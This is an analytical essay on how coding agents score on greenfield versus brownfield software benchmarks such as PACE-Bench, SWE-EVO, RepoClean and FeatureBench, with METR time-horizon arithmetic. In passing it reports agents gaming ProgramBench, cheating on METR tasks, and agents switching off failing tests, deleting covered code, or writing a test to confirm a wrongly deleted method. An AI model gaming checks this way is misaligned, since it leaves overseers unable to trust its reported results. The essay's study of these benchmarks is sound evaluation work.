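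A reader commenting under Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) argues that most MirrorCode targets are collections of standard functions with little architecture connecting them, so a task of several weeks breaks down into many short ones that suit language models well. Gotree partly fits this description. Divided evenly across 40 commands, Epoch's estimate is 2 to 17 hours per command. The commands presumably share code that the agent still has to organize, so the objection goes too far if it means that agents solved only small problems. But a job can be long because it has many parts or because its parts depend on each other, and agents may find the first kind much easier. The wholesaler's four tax calculations are a small example of the second kind.

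### Memorized source code

Most of these target programs are public, so an agent might be recalling one from its training rather than working out how to build it.

Epoch screened the MirrorCode programs for signs of memorization. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed on some that did. If success came mainly from recall, agents should have tended to succeed on the programs with signs of memorization and fail on the others. Epoch concludes that memorization did not dominate the results but can't rule out that it helped.

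Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* that two pieces of code can do the same thing while looking quite different, so a screen for copied text would not catch a model that had learned a program's logic. They compared a version of Olmo-3-32B that had seen the target code in training with one that had not, and measured how closely each model's output matched the target in function and wording. Nobody has published such a comparison for MirrorCode, and it would be hard to make one for commercial models whose training data is secret.

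Zero2Repo provides a cruder test. It deliberately draws its first 11 tasks from well-known projects that models have very likely seen, and replaces the project names to remove obvious clues. The other six tasks come from mostly newer or more obscure projects. Grouped this way, the published results show 100 successes in 198 runs (51%) on the well-known projects and 34 in 108 (31%) on the others.

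Familiarity could explain that gap, but so could other differences, because the second group includes both of the C programs and the only one in Zig, a fairly new language. None of the 18 combinations solved one of the C programs, a library of navigation filters. The strongest combination had almost no gap, solving 10 of the 11 well-known projects and five of the six others. Familiarity may matter more for weaker models, but six tasks are too few to establish that.

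Cheating is a separate problem from memorization, and a bigger concern on ProgramBench than on MirrorCode. Snorkel AI (2026) notes that ProgramBench's team found agents gaming the benchmark even without internet access. Cheating would normally raise scores, so it can't explain why ProgramBench's were so low.

### What people supplied

The 19-day MirrorCode run had no human intervention, but people had supplied a finished program, its documentation and a large set of tests before it began.

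The big demonstration projects of 2026 had a similar advantage. The web browser and Anthropic's C compiler, which Cotra cites, are new versions of familiar kinds of software. C has a published standard, and anyone can check what a C program should do by compiling it with an existing compiler and running it. Browsers also have public standards, and there are existing browsers to compare against. People didn't have to invent the product, though they still had to choose the goal and decide which imperfections were acceptable.

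There is some experimental evidence that precise, frequent feedback helps even when the information about the goal stays the same. In *CODESPEC* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an agent turned its own plan for a feature into executable checks. Some confirmed that the planned pieces of code existed and connected properly, and others tested how they behaved. The agent ran the checks as it worked and corrected whatever failed. On FeatureBench's existing repositories, it passed an average of 49.9% of the required tests, compared with 46.1% for the best alternative using the same model.

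The number of completed tasks rose only slightly, from 26 to 28 of 200. On a separate set of 100 tasks, a simpler scaffold completed 24 and CodeSpec only 17, even though CodeSpec passed more of the individual tests. Wang and colleagues also report that the method carries over to the greenfield tasks in NL2Repo-Bench. Better feedback therefore helps agents in both settings, but the checks an agent writes for itself can't correct a misunderstanding of what the user wanted.

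None of these benchmarks resembles the shop owner's request to "make me something for invoices". That job also starts from an empty workspace, but it has no original program to consult and no exact output to match, and the owner may not know what is wrong until the first customer complains. High scores on MirrorCode or Zero2Repo are weak evidence of how well an agent would handle it. The scores also don't measure how easy the new code will be to change. Yang and colleagues found in the ProgramBench paper that models tend to put everything in one large file, unlike human programmers. Tests of a program's output don't penalize that, though it may make it harder for someone to add a tax rule later.

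MirrorCode may be a better guide to brownfield jobs that involve rewriting an existing system without changing its behaviour. If the wholesaler wanted to move its twenty-year-old invoicing system to a modern programming language without changing a single invoice, an agent could run the old and new versions on thousands of past orders and compare the results. That would test whether the new code preserved the exception that a customer negotiated long ago, provided that one of those orders triggers it.

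## Scores on work inside existing systems

In late 2026, agents still finished only a minority of the tasks on several benchmarks set in mature code. The best agent fully completed 14% of requests on PACE-Bench, which uses Alibaba repositories, and the best agent on RepoClean, which tests the removal of obsolete code, solved 23%. But Claude Opus 5.5 has scored 89.9% (Yuan, Zhou et al., *RepoClean*, 2026) on SWE-bench Pro, which is also set in existing repositories, so old code alone can't explain the low scores on the harder benchmarks. More likely explanations are unstated requirements and large sets of changes in which every part has to work.

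### PACE-Bench

PACE-Bench is based on real sessions at Alibaba's Taobao and Tmall Group in which a developer worked with a coding agent and eventually accepted the code. Liu and colleagues selected 43 of these sessions and rewrote each request as a single requirements document. In 32 cases, the document includes clarifications that the developer made only later in the session. A new agent receives the document and the repository as it was before the work began, and must make the whole change alone. The median change is 1,465 lines across 15 files.

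Scoring relies on 750 acceptance points, or about 17 per task. To draft them, one automated pass read only the requirements and another read only the accepted change. A further pass reconciled the two lists, and business experts reviewed the result. When an agent submits its work, a program first rejects clear violations of explicit constraints. It then follows the connections between parts of the code to collect the passages relevant to each point. Claude Opus 4.8 reads those passages and judges the point covered, partial or missing. Nobody runs the code. The score for a task is

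$$S = 100 \times \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_i w_i},$$

where $v_i$ is 1 for a covered point, 0.5 for a partial one and 0 for a missing one. The weight $w_i$ reflects the point's business importance and how directly a reviewer can check it. A request counts as completely delivered only if it scores at least 95 and no point is missing.

In October 2026, GPT-5.6-Sol had the best mean score, 78.1, and completed six of the 43 requests (14.0%). The other seven main models averaged 52.1 to 68.8 and completed one to four requests each. Claude Opus 4.8, which was also the judge, came fifth with 61.7, so it doesn't seem to have favoured its own work much. The test did not include GPT-6 Astra, which led Zero2Repo that month.

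A mean of 78.1 sounds much closer to success than six requests out of 43, but long lists of requirements produce this kind of gap. On a task with 17 equally weighted points, one partial verdict leaves a score of 97, which passes, and two leave 94, which fails. An agent with an independent 78% chance of meeting each point would meet all 17 with probability

$$0.78^{17} \approx 0.015,$$

or about once in 70 tasks. GPT-5.6-Sol did roughly nine times better than that, so its misses must have been concentrated in some requests, leaving others nearly clean. Whether the strict rule is appropriate depends on the use. A developer who plans to read and finish the code may be glad to have four fifths of a feature. A company that wants to hand over the request and not look at it again needs all of it.

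Unfinished implementation and missing integration accounted for 72.0% of the credit that the eight main models lost. Missing integration means that the agent wrote a component but didn't connect it to the rest of the system. In the wholesaler's case, the agent might write a correct function for the new tax but fail to call it from one of the four calculations. An agent building a new program also has to connect its parts, but it can choose where the connections go instead of having to find them in an old system.

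Agents also rarely confirmed that their finished code worked. In the common scaffold, GPT-5.6-Sol ran a successful check after its last edit on only five of the 43 tasks. In OpenAI's Codex scaffold, it did so on 16 but completed only six requests. Presumably the repository's checks often don't cover new requirements.

Models scored lower on tasks where the document left more requirements to be inferred. Liu and colleagues grouped the tasks by the share of acceptance points that the document didn't state directly. The eight models averaged 75.0 where that share was below a quarter, 61.6 where it was between a quarter and a half, and 56.8 where it was higher. The number of changed lines had almost no correlation with score (−0.06).

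This suggests that unstated requirements are a bigger obstacle than the amount of code, but the evidence is weaker than it looks from the three averages. The share of inferred points was one of twelve task characteristics that Liu and colleagues explored, and its p-value after correction for multiple comparisons was 0.076, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The estimate for changed lines is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from −0.40 to 0.27, so size could still matter moderately. Because the inferred points are based partly on the accepted change, some may reflect one developer's choices more than what the request implies.

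Giving the agent more documentation didn't solve the problem. On 28 tasks, Liu and colleagues gave Qwen3.7-Max three different selections of material about the repository or its engineering practices. The change in mean score ranged from −1.5 to +0.7 points. Agents may lack company knowledge that maintainers remember but nobody has written down, or they may have used the material poorly.

The scoring looks fairly reliable. Three annotators reviewed all 750 verdicts on one set of Qwen3.7-Max's work and agreed with 95.2% of them, and empty or irrelevant submissions scored zero. However, the annotators could see the judge's verdicts and evidence, which may have swayed them, and a judge that only reads code can miss errors that would appear when the code runs. The small number of tasks is a bigger limitation. Six successes in 43 give a 95% interval from about 7% to 27%, so GPT-5.6-Sol's lead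 over models with four successes is weak evidence that it is more capable. Results also vary from run to run. In three attempts at the whole benchmark, Qwen3.7-Max completed four requests at least once but only two every time.

These tasks have no independent human score. The accepted changes average 98.35, but Liu and colleagues derived the acceptance points partly from those same changes. Each change also came from a session in which a developer guided an agent. These pairs finished jobs that agents alone mostly didn't, which suggests that the developer's guidance matters a lot. But the benchmark includes only sessions that ended in accepted code, so it can't show how often such pairs fail.

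Agents may also be useful to a company well before they can complete requests alone. Liu and colleagues used the benchmark to improve Alibaba's scaffold. Three successive versions raised Claude Opus 4.5's mean score from 59.4 to 63.0, though each completed only one request. During the wider rollout, the mean time to deliver a requirement fell from 30 days in February to 14 in August. The rollout had no comparison group, so other changes at the company could explain some or all of the drop.

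### Whole releases of open-source projects

Other benchmarks test agents on mature open-source code, where outsiders can inspect the tasks. *SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) cites older reviews that put maintaining and evolving existing code at up to 80% of software effort. In its benchmark, an agent receives one version of a Python project and the notes for its next release, and has to make all the changes the notes describe. The 48 tasks come from seven projects, and the average solution edits 611 lines in 21 files. The agent's code must pass every test of the new and existing behaviour, an average of 874 tests per task.

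In results from early 2026, GPT-5.2 solved 22.9% of these tasks, compared with 72.8% on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.4 solved 25%, which the paper calls the best score. But the paper's results also list 39.6% for GLM-4.7 and 37.5% for GLM-5, two models from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, when they ran in a scaffold called SWE-agent. With the same code and requests in another scaffold, OpenHands, GLM-4.7 solved only 4.2% (two tasks instead of 19) and GLM-5 solved 8.3%.

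Both SWE-EVO and SWE-bench Verified use existing repositories, so GPT-5.2's 50-point drop can't be a penalty for old code as such. Bundling could explain all of it. Suppose that a release consists of separate changes, and that an agent has the same 72.8% chance on each as on a SWE-bench Verified task. Its chance of getting every change right is

$$0.728^4 \approx 0.28 \quad \text{for four changes,} \qquad 0.728^5 \approx 0.20 \quad \text{for five.}$$

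GPT-5.2's 22.9% lies between the two. Real changes vary in difficulty and affect one another, but many SWE-EVO releases contain far more than five changes. No combination of model and scaffold solved about 64% of the tasks. Those tasks averaged 14.8 linked pull requests (proposed code changes), compared with 1.7 for the easiest group. Size therefore seems to matter when the changes are separate and all must succeed.

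The step limit may also have lowered scores, since Le and colleagues allowed each agent about 100 steps, which is tight for a change across 21 files. They also used a model to label the causes of failed runs, and it attributed more than 60% of GPT-5's failures to misread or neglected instructions and few to faulty syntax or tool use. That fits PACE-Bench's finding about inferred requirements, though nobody has checked the labels against human judgment.

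### Obsolete code and outdated tests

Some maintenance work never appears in a request. For example, developers who replace a feature are supposed to remove the old version and update the tests that depended on it. Two 2026 benchmarks measure how well agents do this.

For RepoClean, Yuan and colleagues collected code that had been removed from 34 Python projects and put it back into the current versions, which made previously passing tests fail. The agent has to find and remove the obsolete code while leaving the current implementation intact. On average, a task requires deleting 257 lines across 16 files.

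In November 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 23.0% of the 200 tasks, although it deleted 76.2% of the obsolete lines on average. Part of the difficulty was distinguishing obsolete code from code that was still needed. On the 113 tasks where some tests passed at the start, the seven models broke at least one working test file in 115 of 791 runs (14.5%). In one of these runs, Kimi K3 deleted a method that the current code still needed, then wrote a test, which passed, to confirm that the method was gone.

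Agents removed much less obsolete code when they weren't asked to clean up. On a 40-task subset, Yuan and colleagues replaced the cleanup instruction with a general request to repair the software. The share of obsolete lines that GPT-6.1 Sol deleted fell from 69.5% to 37.2%, and two other models showed similar drops. GPT-6.1 Sol still solved 15% of the tasks under either instruction. An agent can therefore pass the tests while leaving behind a good deal of obsolete code, which someone will have to read and understand later.

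These tasks are artificial in that the reinserted code breaks an average of 39 test files per task, whereas obsolete code in a real repository can remain for years without breaking anything. These failures give agents a strong clue that something is wrong, but they also create conflicts that a developer might never encounter.

Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?*, studied the tests themselves. Their benchmark, TEBench, has 314 tasks from ten Java projects. In each one, a developer has changed the program, and the agent must work out which tests need changing and where new ones belong. Shang and colleagues compare its choices with the developer's own edits. Precision $P$ is the share of the agent's choices that match the developer's, recall $R$ is the share of the developer's choices that the agent also made, and F1 combines them:

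$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

In May 2026, all seven combinations of model and scaffold had F1 scores between 45.7% and 49.4%. GPT-5.3 Codex in Codex scored highest, with a precision of 43.4% and a recall of 57.4%. Agents did best on tests that the code change had broken, with an average F1 of 60%. They did worst on stale tests, which still pass but no longer check the right thing, with an average of 36%. For example, the developer of jsoup, a library for processing web pages, changed how it places line breaks, but an existing test removed line breaks before comparing results. The test kept passing, so an agent that looks only at failing tests would miss it.

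Shang and colleagues attribute the narrow range of scores to the difficulty of the work. Another possible explanation is that developers disagree about which tests to edit, in which case no agent could come close to 100%. A second developer's choices on the same tasks would help distinguish these explanations, but agents were scored only against the original developer's edits.

### Moving old systems to newer technology

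Modernization means moving existing software to a newer platform while keeping its behaviour. Upgrading the language version is a fairly mild form of it. *FreshBrew* (May, Misra and colleagues, 2025) had agents move 228 open-source projects from Java 8 to Java 17. The best model in October 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash, succeeded on 52.3%. That score is now mainly of historical interest, but its breakdown is still instructive. The model got 79.8% of the projects to compile and 63.2% to pass all their original tests. To count as a success, a project's tests also had to exercise nearly as much of the code as before, a rule that catches agents that switch off failing tests or delete the code those tests cover. About one in six of the projects that passed their original tests failed this check.

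May and colleagues also warn that open-source projects are easier than company systems, which often depend on private or modified libraries and have strict rules for approving changes. Their benchmark includes only well-tested projects, so it excludes the poorly tested code that a maintainer might most want help with.

Translating a whole program into another language is harder to classify, because the agent has to preserve the old behaviour but can organize the new code however it likes. *RepoMod-Bench* (Li, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a program's complete source code and an empty folder in which to rebuild it. In February 2026, Li and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, each in two scaffolds, on 21 projects. The average share of hidden tests passed fell from 91.3% on projects under 10,000 lines to 66.9% on medium-sized ones and 15.3% on those above 50,000 lines. Only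 three projects were under 10,000 lines.

The agents often gave up early. They had four hours per project, but each combination averaged between 16 and 39 minutes. Codex wrote 1,059 lines to replace Hugo, a website generator with 122,000. Small mistakes also lowered scores sharply. In one translation of a tool that counts lines of code, an off-by-one error made 96% of the tests fail.

By contrast, the newer Claude Opus 4.7 did far better a few months later, when it spent 14 hours rebuilding MirrorCode's gotree. Gotree is smaller than RepoMod-Bench's large projects, but the model also had visible tests, which RepoMod-Bench doesn't provide. A lack of persistence and feedback may therefore explain much of the low score on large translations. Li and colleagues work for Modelcode AI, a code-modernization company, so they have a commercial interest in finding that general-purpose agents struggle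 with large migrations.

There is little evidence on very old business systems. The nearest match to the wholesaler's situation is *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents*, a case study by Alves, Politowski and Montandon (2026). They used Claude Opus 4.6 to move 12 features of a shopping mall management system from Visual Basic 6 to C#. The system had been in production for over two decades. The engineer who maintains it had catalogued 331 business rules and database operations in the old code, and checked how many the new code preserved. The model preserved 92% in simple features, 81% in medium ones and 47% in the two most complex, which handle utility consumption and purchase approvals.

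The overall 70% appears to count every rule and operation equally, so the two complex features weigh heavily. Counting the 12 features equally would give about 81%. The agent attempted each migration once, without human feedback. Attempts took five minutes on average, and the complex ones cost about $10 each, so the results are closer to a first draft than to the best an agent could do. One of the study's authors did the checking alone.

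*Dhaani* (Surana and Srinivasan, 2026) reports better results on scientific code in Fortran, a language from the 1950s. The tool it describes maps how data moves through a program before a model rewrites it in Python. Across 50 repositories, its translations passed 327 of 382 checks against the original (85.6%), while each of two direct translation methods passed 83 (21.7%). The direct translations were about as accurate where they ran, but roughly three quarters of the checks couldn't run on them. As on PACE-Bench, the individual pieces were often right but the whole was incomplete. The tool's own developers made the comparison, and they checked selected routines, so a program that passes could still fail elsewhere.

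Suitable test material is scarce for COBOL, the language of many bank and government mainframes (large central computers). *Spec2COBOLRot* (2026) explains that representative production programs are rarely openly available, and proposes using agents to generate realistic substitutes. *COBOL-Coder* (2026) introduces a benchmark for translating between COBOL and Java, and reports that a specially trained model substantially outperformed general-purpose ones. Experienced COBOL developers found the model useful for migration, but said that real use still requires human oversight and knowledge of the wider system. Translating a program is very different from changing a bank's live payment system, and there is little public evidence about how well agents would make such changes.

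### Why low scores don't measure a brownfield penalty

The best results on these benchmarks come from different models and measure different things:

| Benchmark or study | Best result | Model and date | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACE-Bench | 14.0% | GPT-5.6-Sol, October 2026 | Requests completely delivered |
| SWE-EVO | 39.6% | GLM-4.7, early 2026 | Releases that pass every test |
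| RepoClean | 23.0% | GPT-6 Astra, November 2026 | Cleanups that pass every test |
| TEBench | 49.4% | GPT-5.3 Codex, May 2026 | Agreement with developers' test edits (F1) |
| FreshBrew | 52.3% | Gemini 2.5 Flash, October 2025 | Upgrades that pass every test and keep coverage |
| RepoMod-Bench | 48.2% | Claude Opus 4.5, February 2026 | Hidden tests passed, averaged over projects |
| Visual Basic case study | 70% | Claude Opus 4.6, August 2026 | Rules and database operations preserved |

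A gap between one of these scores and a score on greenfield work can't be attributed to existing code alone. GPT-6 Astra solved 88% of the greenfield tasks in Zero2Repo and 23% of the tasks in RepoClean, and it had to pass every test on both. But the scaffolds, programming languages and kinds of work also differed, and nothing indicates that the tasks would take a person equally long. On another pair of benchmarks the scores are reversed: the best score in May 2026 was zero on ProgramBench, where agents start from nothing, while Claude Opus 5.5 has scored 89.9% on SWE-bench Pro, where they work in existing code.

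Measuring a brownfield penalty requires tasks that take people equally long. None of the scores in the table comes with a human time, so low success could simply reflect long tasks. Take an agent with a 16-hour horizon and the slope of 0.6 used earlier. METR's curve gives it a 14% chance of success on a task that takes a person about 130 hours:

$$\log_2 \frac{t}{16} = \frac{\ln(0.86/0.14)}{0.6} \approx 3.0, \qquad t \approx 16 \times 2^{3.0} \approx 130 \text{ hours}.$$

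If a typical PACE-Bench request would take an engineer three weeks, the curve predicts that an agent with that horizon would score 14% even without a brownfield penalty. If it would take two days, the curve predicts 50%, which would leave a large gap to explain. A change of 1,465 lines could plausibly take either amount of time. Alibaba's delivery times don't show which estimate is right, because they are in calendar days and include time when nobody was writing code.

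## Comparisons that change one feature of the task

Existing code alone doesn't seem to make brownfield work hard for agents. In the closest thing to a controlled test, the strongest agents did somewhat better when they added a feature to an existing repository than when they wrote one from scratch. Showing agents the tests made a much bigger difference. Other comparisons suggest that agents struggle when feedback is unclear or when a job depends on knowledge they lack. Most of these comparisons are small, though, and several change more than one thing.

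### Features with and without a repository

The controlled test uses *FeatureBench*, a benchmark in which agents try to restore working code deleted from 24 open-source Python projects. To choose what to delete, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran each project's tests and recorded which functions the tests used. They removed the functions behind one feature, except any that a sample of other tests relied on. Then they checked that the feature's own tests failed and that the other tests still passed.

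In most tasks, the agent gets a repository with a feature removed and has to put it back. In the others, it gets none of the original code and has to write the functionality from scratch. Both kinds of prompt describe the required behaviour and give the names, inputs and outputs of the functions that the tests will call. A task counts as solved only if the agent's code passes every test.

| Model and scaffold | Tasks solved, existing repository | Tasks solved, from scratch | Tests passed, existing repository | Tests passed, from scratch |
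|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex, Codex | 13.9% | 5.9% | 43.0% | 35.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code | 11.4% | 8.8% | 43.6% | 41.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, OpenHands | 11.4% | 5.9% | 46.2% | 42.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini CLI | 4.8% | 5.9% | 32.1% | 34.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, OpenHands | 4.8% | 5.9% | 20.8% | 32.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, OpenHands | 4.2% | 5.9% | 29.0% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder, OpenHands | 3.6% | 2.9% | 22.4% | 35.2% |

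Zhou and colleagues conclude that building from scratch is substantially harder, but their results support this only for the three strongest combinations. The other four passed a larger share of the tests when building from scratch, and three of those four also solved a larger share of the tasks.

Even the biggest gap could easily be luck. The percentages imply 166 tasks in existing repositories and only 34 from scratch, so a score of 5.9% means two solved tasks. If GPT-5.1-Codex had a 13.9% chance on every from-scratch task, the same as its score in existing repositories, its probability of solving two or fewer would be

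$$\sum_{k=0}^{2} \binom{34}{k}\, 0.139^{k}\, 0.861^{34-k} \approx 0.13.$$

Zhou and colleagues say that they held everything constant except the initial code. But at most 34 features can appear in both forms, and the paper compares scores on all 166 tasks with scores on all 34 instead of matching them feature by feature. If the features in the smaller set are easier or harder than average, that would also affect the comparison.

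Removing the repository also takes away a lot of help, because the surrounding code shows an agent how the feature fits into the program and gives clues about the feature's intended behavior. Without that code, the agent has to work out the whole structure itself. This is probably why the stronger models did better with a repository, since they may be better at using the clues.

Existing code helps agents an unusual amount in FeatureBench, because the project's developers wrote it with the missing feature in place, so everything that should connect to the feature is already there. The wholesaler's invoicing system was not built around the new tax rule, and whoever adds the rule has to alter four calculations that already work. FeatureBench therefore tests whether agents can add code to an old system, which is only part of the difficulty of working with old code.

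Existing code did cause some problems. When Claude Opus 4.5 failed, the most common error was a reference to a name that the program couldn't find, which tends to happen when a feature spans several files and the agent doesn't edit them all consistently. The model also often guessed how a component in another file worked instead of opening the file. An engineer who did that in the wholesaler's system would probably miss the calculation that contains the customer's exception.

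### Visible tests and larger changes

On a random sample of 30 FeatureBench tasks, Zhou and colleagues also let the agents see the tests that would score their work. Gemini 3 Pro went from solving three tasks to 18, and GPT-5.1-Codex from six to 19. These are gains of 50 and 43 percentage points, whereas the difference between starting from an existing repository and starting from scratch was at most eight points.

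This result is the best evidence that the ability to check work matters more to agents than whether the code is old. It also supports the earlier explanation for why agents did so much better on MirrorCode, where they can see most of the tests, than on ProgramBench, where they see none. But tests also contain details of what the program should do, and an agent can write code that passes the visible tests but doesn't handle other cases. The experiment therefore combines two of the differences between the invoicing jobs, how fully the request states what the client wants and whether a program can check the result.

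Changing only the prompts had less effect. When Zhou and colleagues removed the function names and descriptions of inputs and outputs, Gemini 3 Pro solved one task instead of three, and GPT-5.1-Codex solved five instead of six. When an engineer with five years of experience revised all 30 prompts, Gemini 3 Pro's score stayed the same and GPT-5.1-Codex solved one more task. Badly written prompts are therefore unlikely to explain most of the failures, although 30 tasks are too few to measure small effects.

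Another comparison keeps the existing code roughly constant and changes the task. FeatureBench shares eight repositories with SWE-bench. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 5.2% of the FeatureBench tasks from those repositories, but 74.4% of SWE-bench Verified. The average SWE-bench solution changes 33 lines and has to make nine failing tests pass, compared with 790 lines and 63 tests for the average FeatureBench solution in an existing repository. An agent that does well on one kind of task in a codebase can fail almost all tasks of another kind there, so the 74.4% score is not a general measure of how well the model can work in these projects.

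All these models date from the second half of 2025, and newer ones would presumably score higher throughout. It is unknown whether they would gain more from an existing repository or from starting from scratch. The difference between stronger and weaker models in the table suggests that the answer could change as models improve.

### Messier tasks

Unlike FeatureBench, METR's messiness analysis has human times, so it can show whether agents do worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones that take people equally long. Kwa and colleagues scored the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 features that are common in real work and rare in test suites, such as limited resources, novel situations and an environment that changes while the agent is working. They then compared success rates while controlling for how long the tasks take people.

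Agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length. This is direct evidence that a suite of clean tasks can make agents look more capable than they would be on ordinary work. But a messiness score adds up many features, so the result doesn't show which of them lowered performance. Messiness is also distinct from brownfield work. A project that starts from an empty folder can have a tight budget, a novel problem and a changing environment, while a bug fix in a twenty-year-old program can have none of these.

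The agents' failed runs give some indication of which features matter. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model. They noticed that agents still struggled when they lacked clear feedback or had to search for relevant information. Repeating an action that had already failed was the main problem in 12 of the GPT-4 runs but only two of the o1 runs. Giving up too early rose from eight runs to 16, though o1's failures were on harder tasks because it had solved more of the easy ones. Clear feedback might especially help agents avoid giving up too early, since a failing test is an obvious sign that the job isn't finished.

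The tasks in this analysis were not very messy, averaging 3.2 out of 16. Even if every task in the cleaner half had scored zero, the messier half would have averaged only 6.4. The analysis therefore compares clean tasks with moderately clean ones, and the penalty for a job with ten or twelve messiness features could be much larger.

Agents improved at a similar rate on the messier and less messy halves of the tasks, and Kwa and colleagues found no sign of a plateau on the messier half. This suggests that messiness lowers the time horizon without slowing its growth, at least for models released up to early 2025 and within the narrow range of messiness that METR could test. Kwa and colleagues say they can't rule out meaningfully slower progress on the full range of work that software engineers do.

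### Whose time sets the clock

METR's experiment with its own repository kept the task the same and changed who was timed. Kwa and colleagues chose issues that the models couldn't have seen in training. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers to do the same work, so an agent's time horizon depends on whose times go into the calculation.

The conversion is simple if the contractors always take $k$ times as long. Write $t$ for the contractors' time and $h$ for the agent's horizon on the contractors' clock. METR's curve depends only on the difference between their logarithms, and

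$$\log_2 h - \log_2 t = \log_2 \frac{h}{k} - \log_2 \frac{t}{k}.$$

Dividing every task time by $k$ therefore divides the horizon by $k$ and leaves every predicted success rate unchanged. If an agent has a two-hour horizon based on the contractors' times, the same agent has a horizon of 24 minutes based on the maintainers' times if $k$ is 5, and just under seven minutes if $k$ is 18.

Other choices about human times have much smaller effects than the factor of 5 to 18. For example, ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%.

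However, the ratio is unlikely to be constant. It was about 16 for the fix that took a maintainer 5 minutes, and less than 6 for the one that took 20 minutes. The contractors' extra time varied much less, at 76 and 93 minutes. This may be because a newcomer has to spend an hour or more learning the code, whatever the size of the fix.

Suppose that this learning always takes 90 minutes:

| Maintainer's time | Newcomer's time | Ratio |
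|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 95 minutes | 19 |
| 20 minutes | 110 minutes | 5.5 |
| 8 hours | 9 hours 30 minutes | 1.2 |

Suppose agents improve until their horizon on the maintainers' clock has grown from 5 minutes to 8 hours, a 96-fold increase or about 6.6 doublings. On the newcomers' clock, the same improvement raises the horizon from 95 minutes to 9 hours 30 minutes, a sixfold increase or about 2.6 doublings. Because both increases happen over the same period, the doubling time is about two and a half times as long on the newcomers' clock.

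SWE-bench Verified may be a real example of this effect. Its task times are estimates for an engineer who has already spent a few hours getting to know the codebase. Kwa and colleagues calculated horizons from those times and found a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. They found that the estimates understated how long contractors take, especially on the easiest tasks, and suggest this could have made growth look faster.

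When agents are measured against experienced maintainers' completion times rather than newcomers', they start further behind but may catch up faster, because the time a newcomer spends learning the codebase is a smaller share of a long job. This argument's weakness is that it assumes a fixed learning time. A long job often touches more of the codebase, so learning time may grow with the job, and two fixes are too few to show how quickly.

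The experiment can't separate the effects of the old code and the unwritten knowledge in the wholesaler's job, because a maintainer knows both where the relevant lines are and why someone wrote them that way. It does show how much an insider's knowledge helps on small jobs. Such knowledge helps little on METR's main suite because the tasks are self-contained, so the large ratios apply to jobs in ordinary codebases and not to the suite.

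### A search for the features that matter

A 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong examined the METR tasks on which agents do unusually well or badly given the tasks' length, and looked for features that could explain the difference. For example, if METR's curve predicts a 50% success rate for a task and agents succeed 80% of the time, something other than length must be making it easy.

The analyst had GPT-5.4 enter the environment of each HCAST and RE-Bench task, with the same tools as an agent attempting it, and rate the task on about 25 features. Most ratings were yes or no. One feature was whether the task was greenfield, which the analyst defined as creating a significant product from scratch with freedom to choose its structure. Others included whether an agent could easily check its score, whether the task resembled common training material and whether it broke down into much shorter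 pieces. The analyst then compared these ratings with the average results of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex.

The analysis reports no significant advantage for greenfield tasks. The three features that the analyst had named in advance as most promising had small effects, one of them in the wrong direction. In a wider set, only whether the agent could solve the task by combining approaches it already knew had a statistically significant effect in the expected direction. That effect was barely significant, and on only one of three measures.

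This is weak evidence against a large greenfield advantage within METR's suite. The margins of error were wide, so the analysis could have missed real effects. The analyst checked only some of GPT-5.4's ratings, and several features had vague definitions. The yes-or-no ratings also couldn't show that a task was partly greenfield. Errors in the human times would make some tasks falsely look unusually easy or hard, and agents that cheated scored zero even on tasks they might have solved honestly.

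Some of these effects are also hard to detect in METR's suite because its tasks vary little in the features that might matter most. Nearly all of them involve software, and a program can score every one. The analyst still believes that agents are much better at some kinds of task than at others, and suspects that most of the variation within the suite comes from how similar a task is to those the models trained on and whether an agent can improve its work in small steps, measuring the result each time.

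### Cheap checks and new ideas

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has proposed a similar explanation: agents do best on software engineering tasks that are easy and cheap to check and don't require much new thinking. His criteria don't include the age of the code. The greenfield task "make me something for invoices" doesn't meet them, but a brownfield task can if the old system has good tests.

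The LessWrong analysis tried to test this claim by combining ratings of whether an agent could easily check its progress and whether the task needed new ideas. The combined feature was one of the three the analyst had expected to be most promising, but it showed no clear effect. This is only weak evidence against Greenblatt's claim, which is about how such tasks compare with all other work, because the analysis compared METR's tasks only with each other.

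Evidence from outside the suite favours Greenblatt more. FeatureBench's visible tests made checking easy and raised scores enormously. Cotra notes that agents have done better on very well-specified projects, such as a web browser, a C compiler and a port of a very large game, than a naive reading of their time horizons would suggest. METR has speculated that agents do better on MirrorCode than on its own suite because MirrorCode's tasks come with precise specifications that an agent can check, because AI companies already train on similar tasks, or both.

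If agents succeed because they can check their work, a company could help them by writing better tests for its old systems. Those tests might help much less if agents succeed because their developers trained them on similar tasks. The two explanations are hard to separate because tasks that a program can check are also the easiest to use for training.

### Judgment without fast feedback

In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues found that agents seem to trail experts on tasks that call for judgment without clear, fast feedback. In one task, the agent designs an evaluation but can't run a test to learn whether METR's researchers will find it useful. In another, it scores philosophical arguments without a program to confirm its answers.

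Agents are improving at this kind of work too. According to Newsroom America, METR rated the evaluation designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", while those of models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". METR's staff still considered none of the designs useful. The bar is presumably lower than what METR would need to use a design, so agents could meet it and still be of little help.

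Training may explain part of the gap, since reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as it is when choosing a new research direction. Newsroom America reports that the central open question is how far progress on checkable tasks carries over to such tasks. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on these tasks to remain hard to establish.

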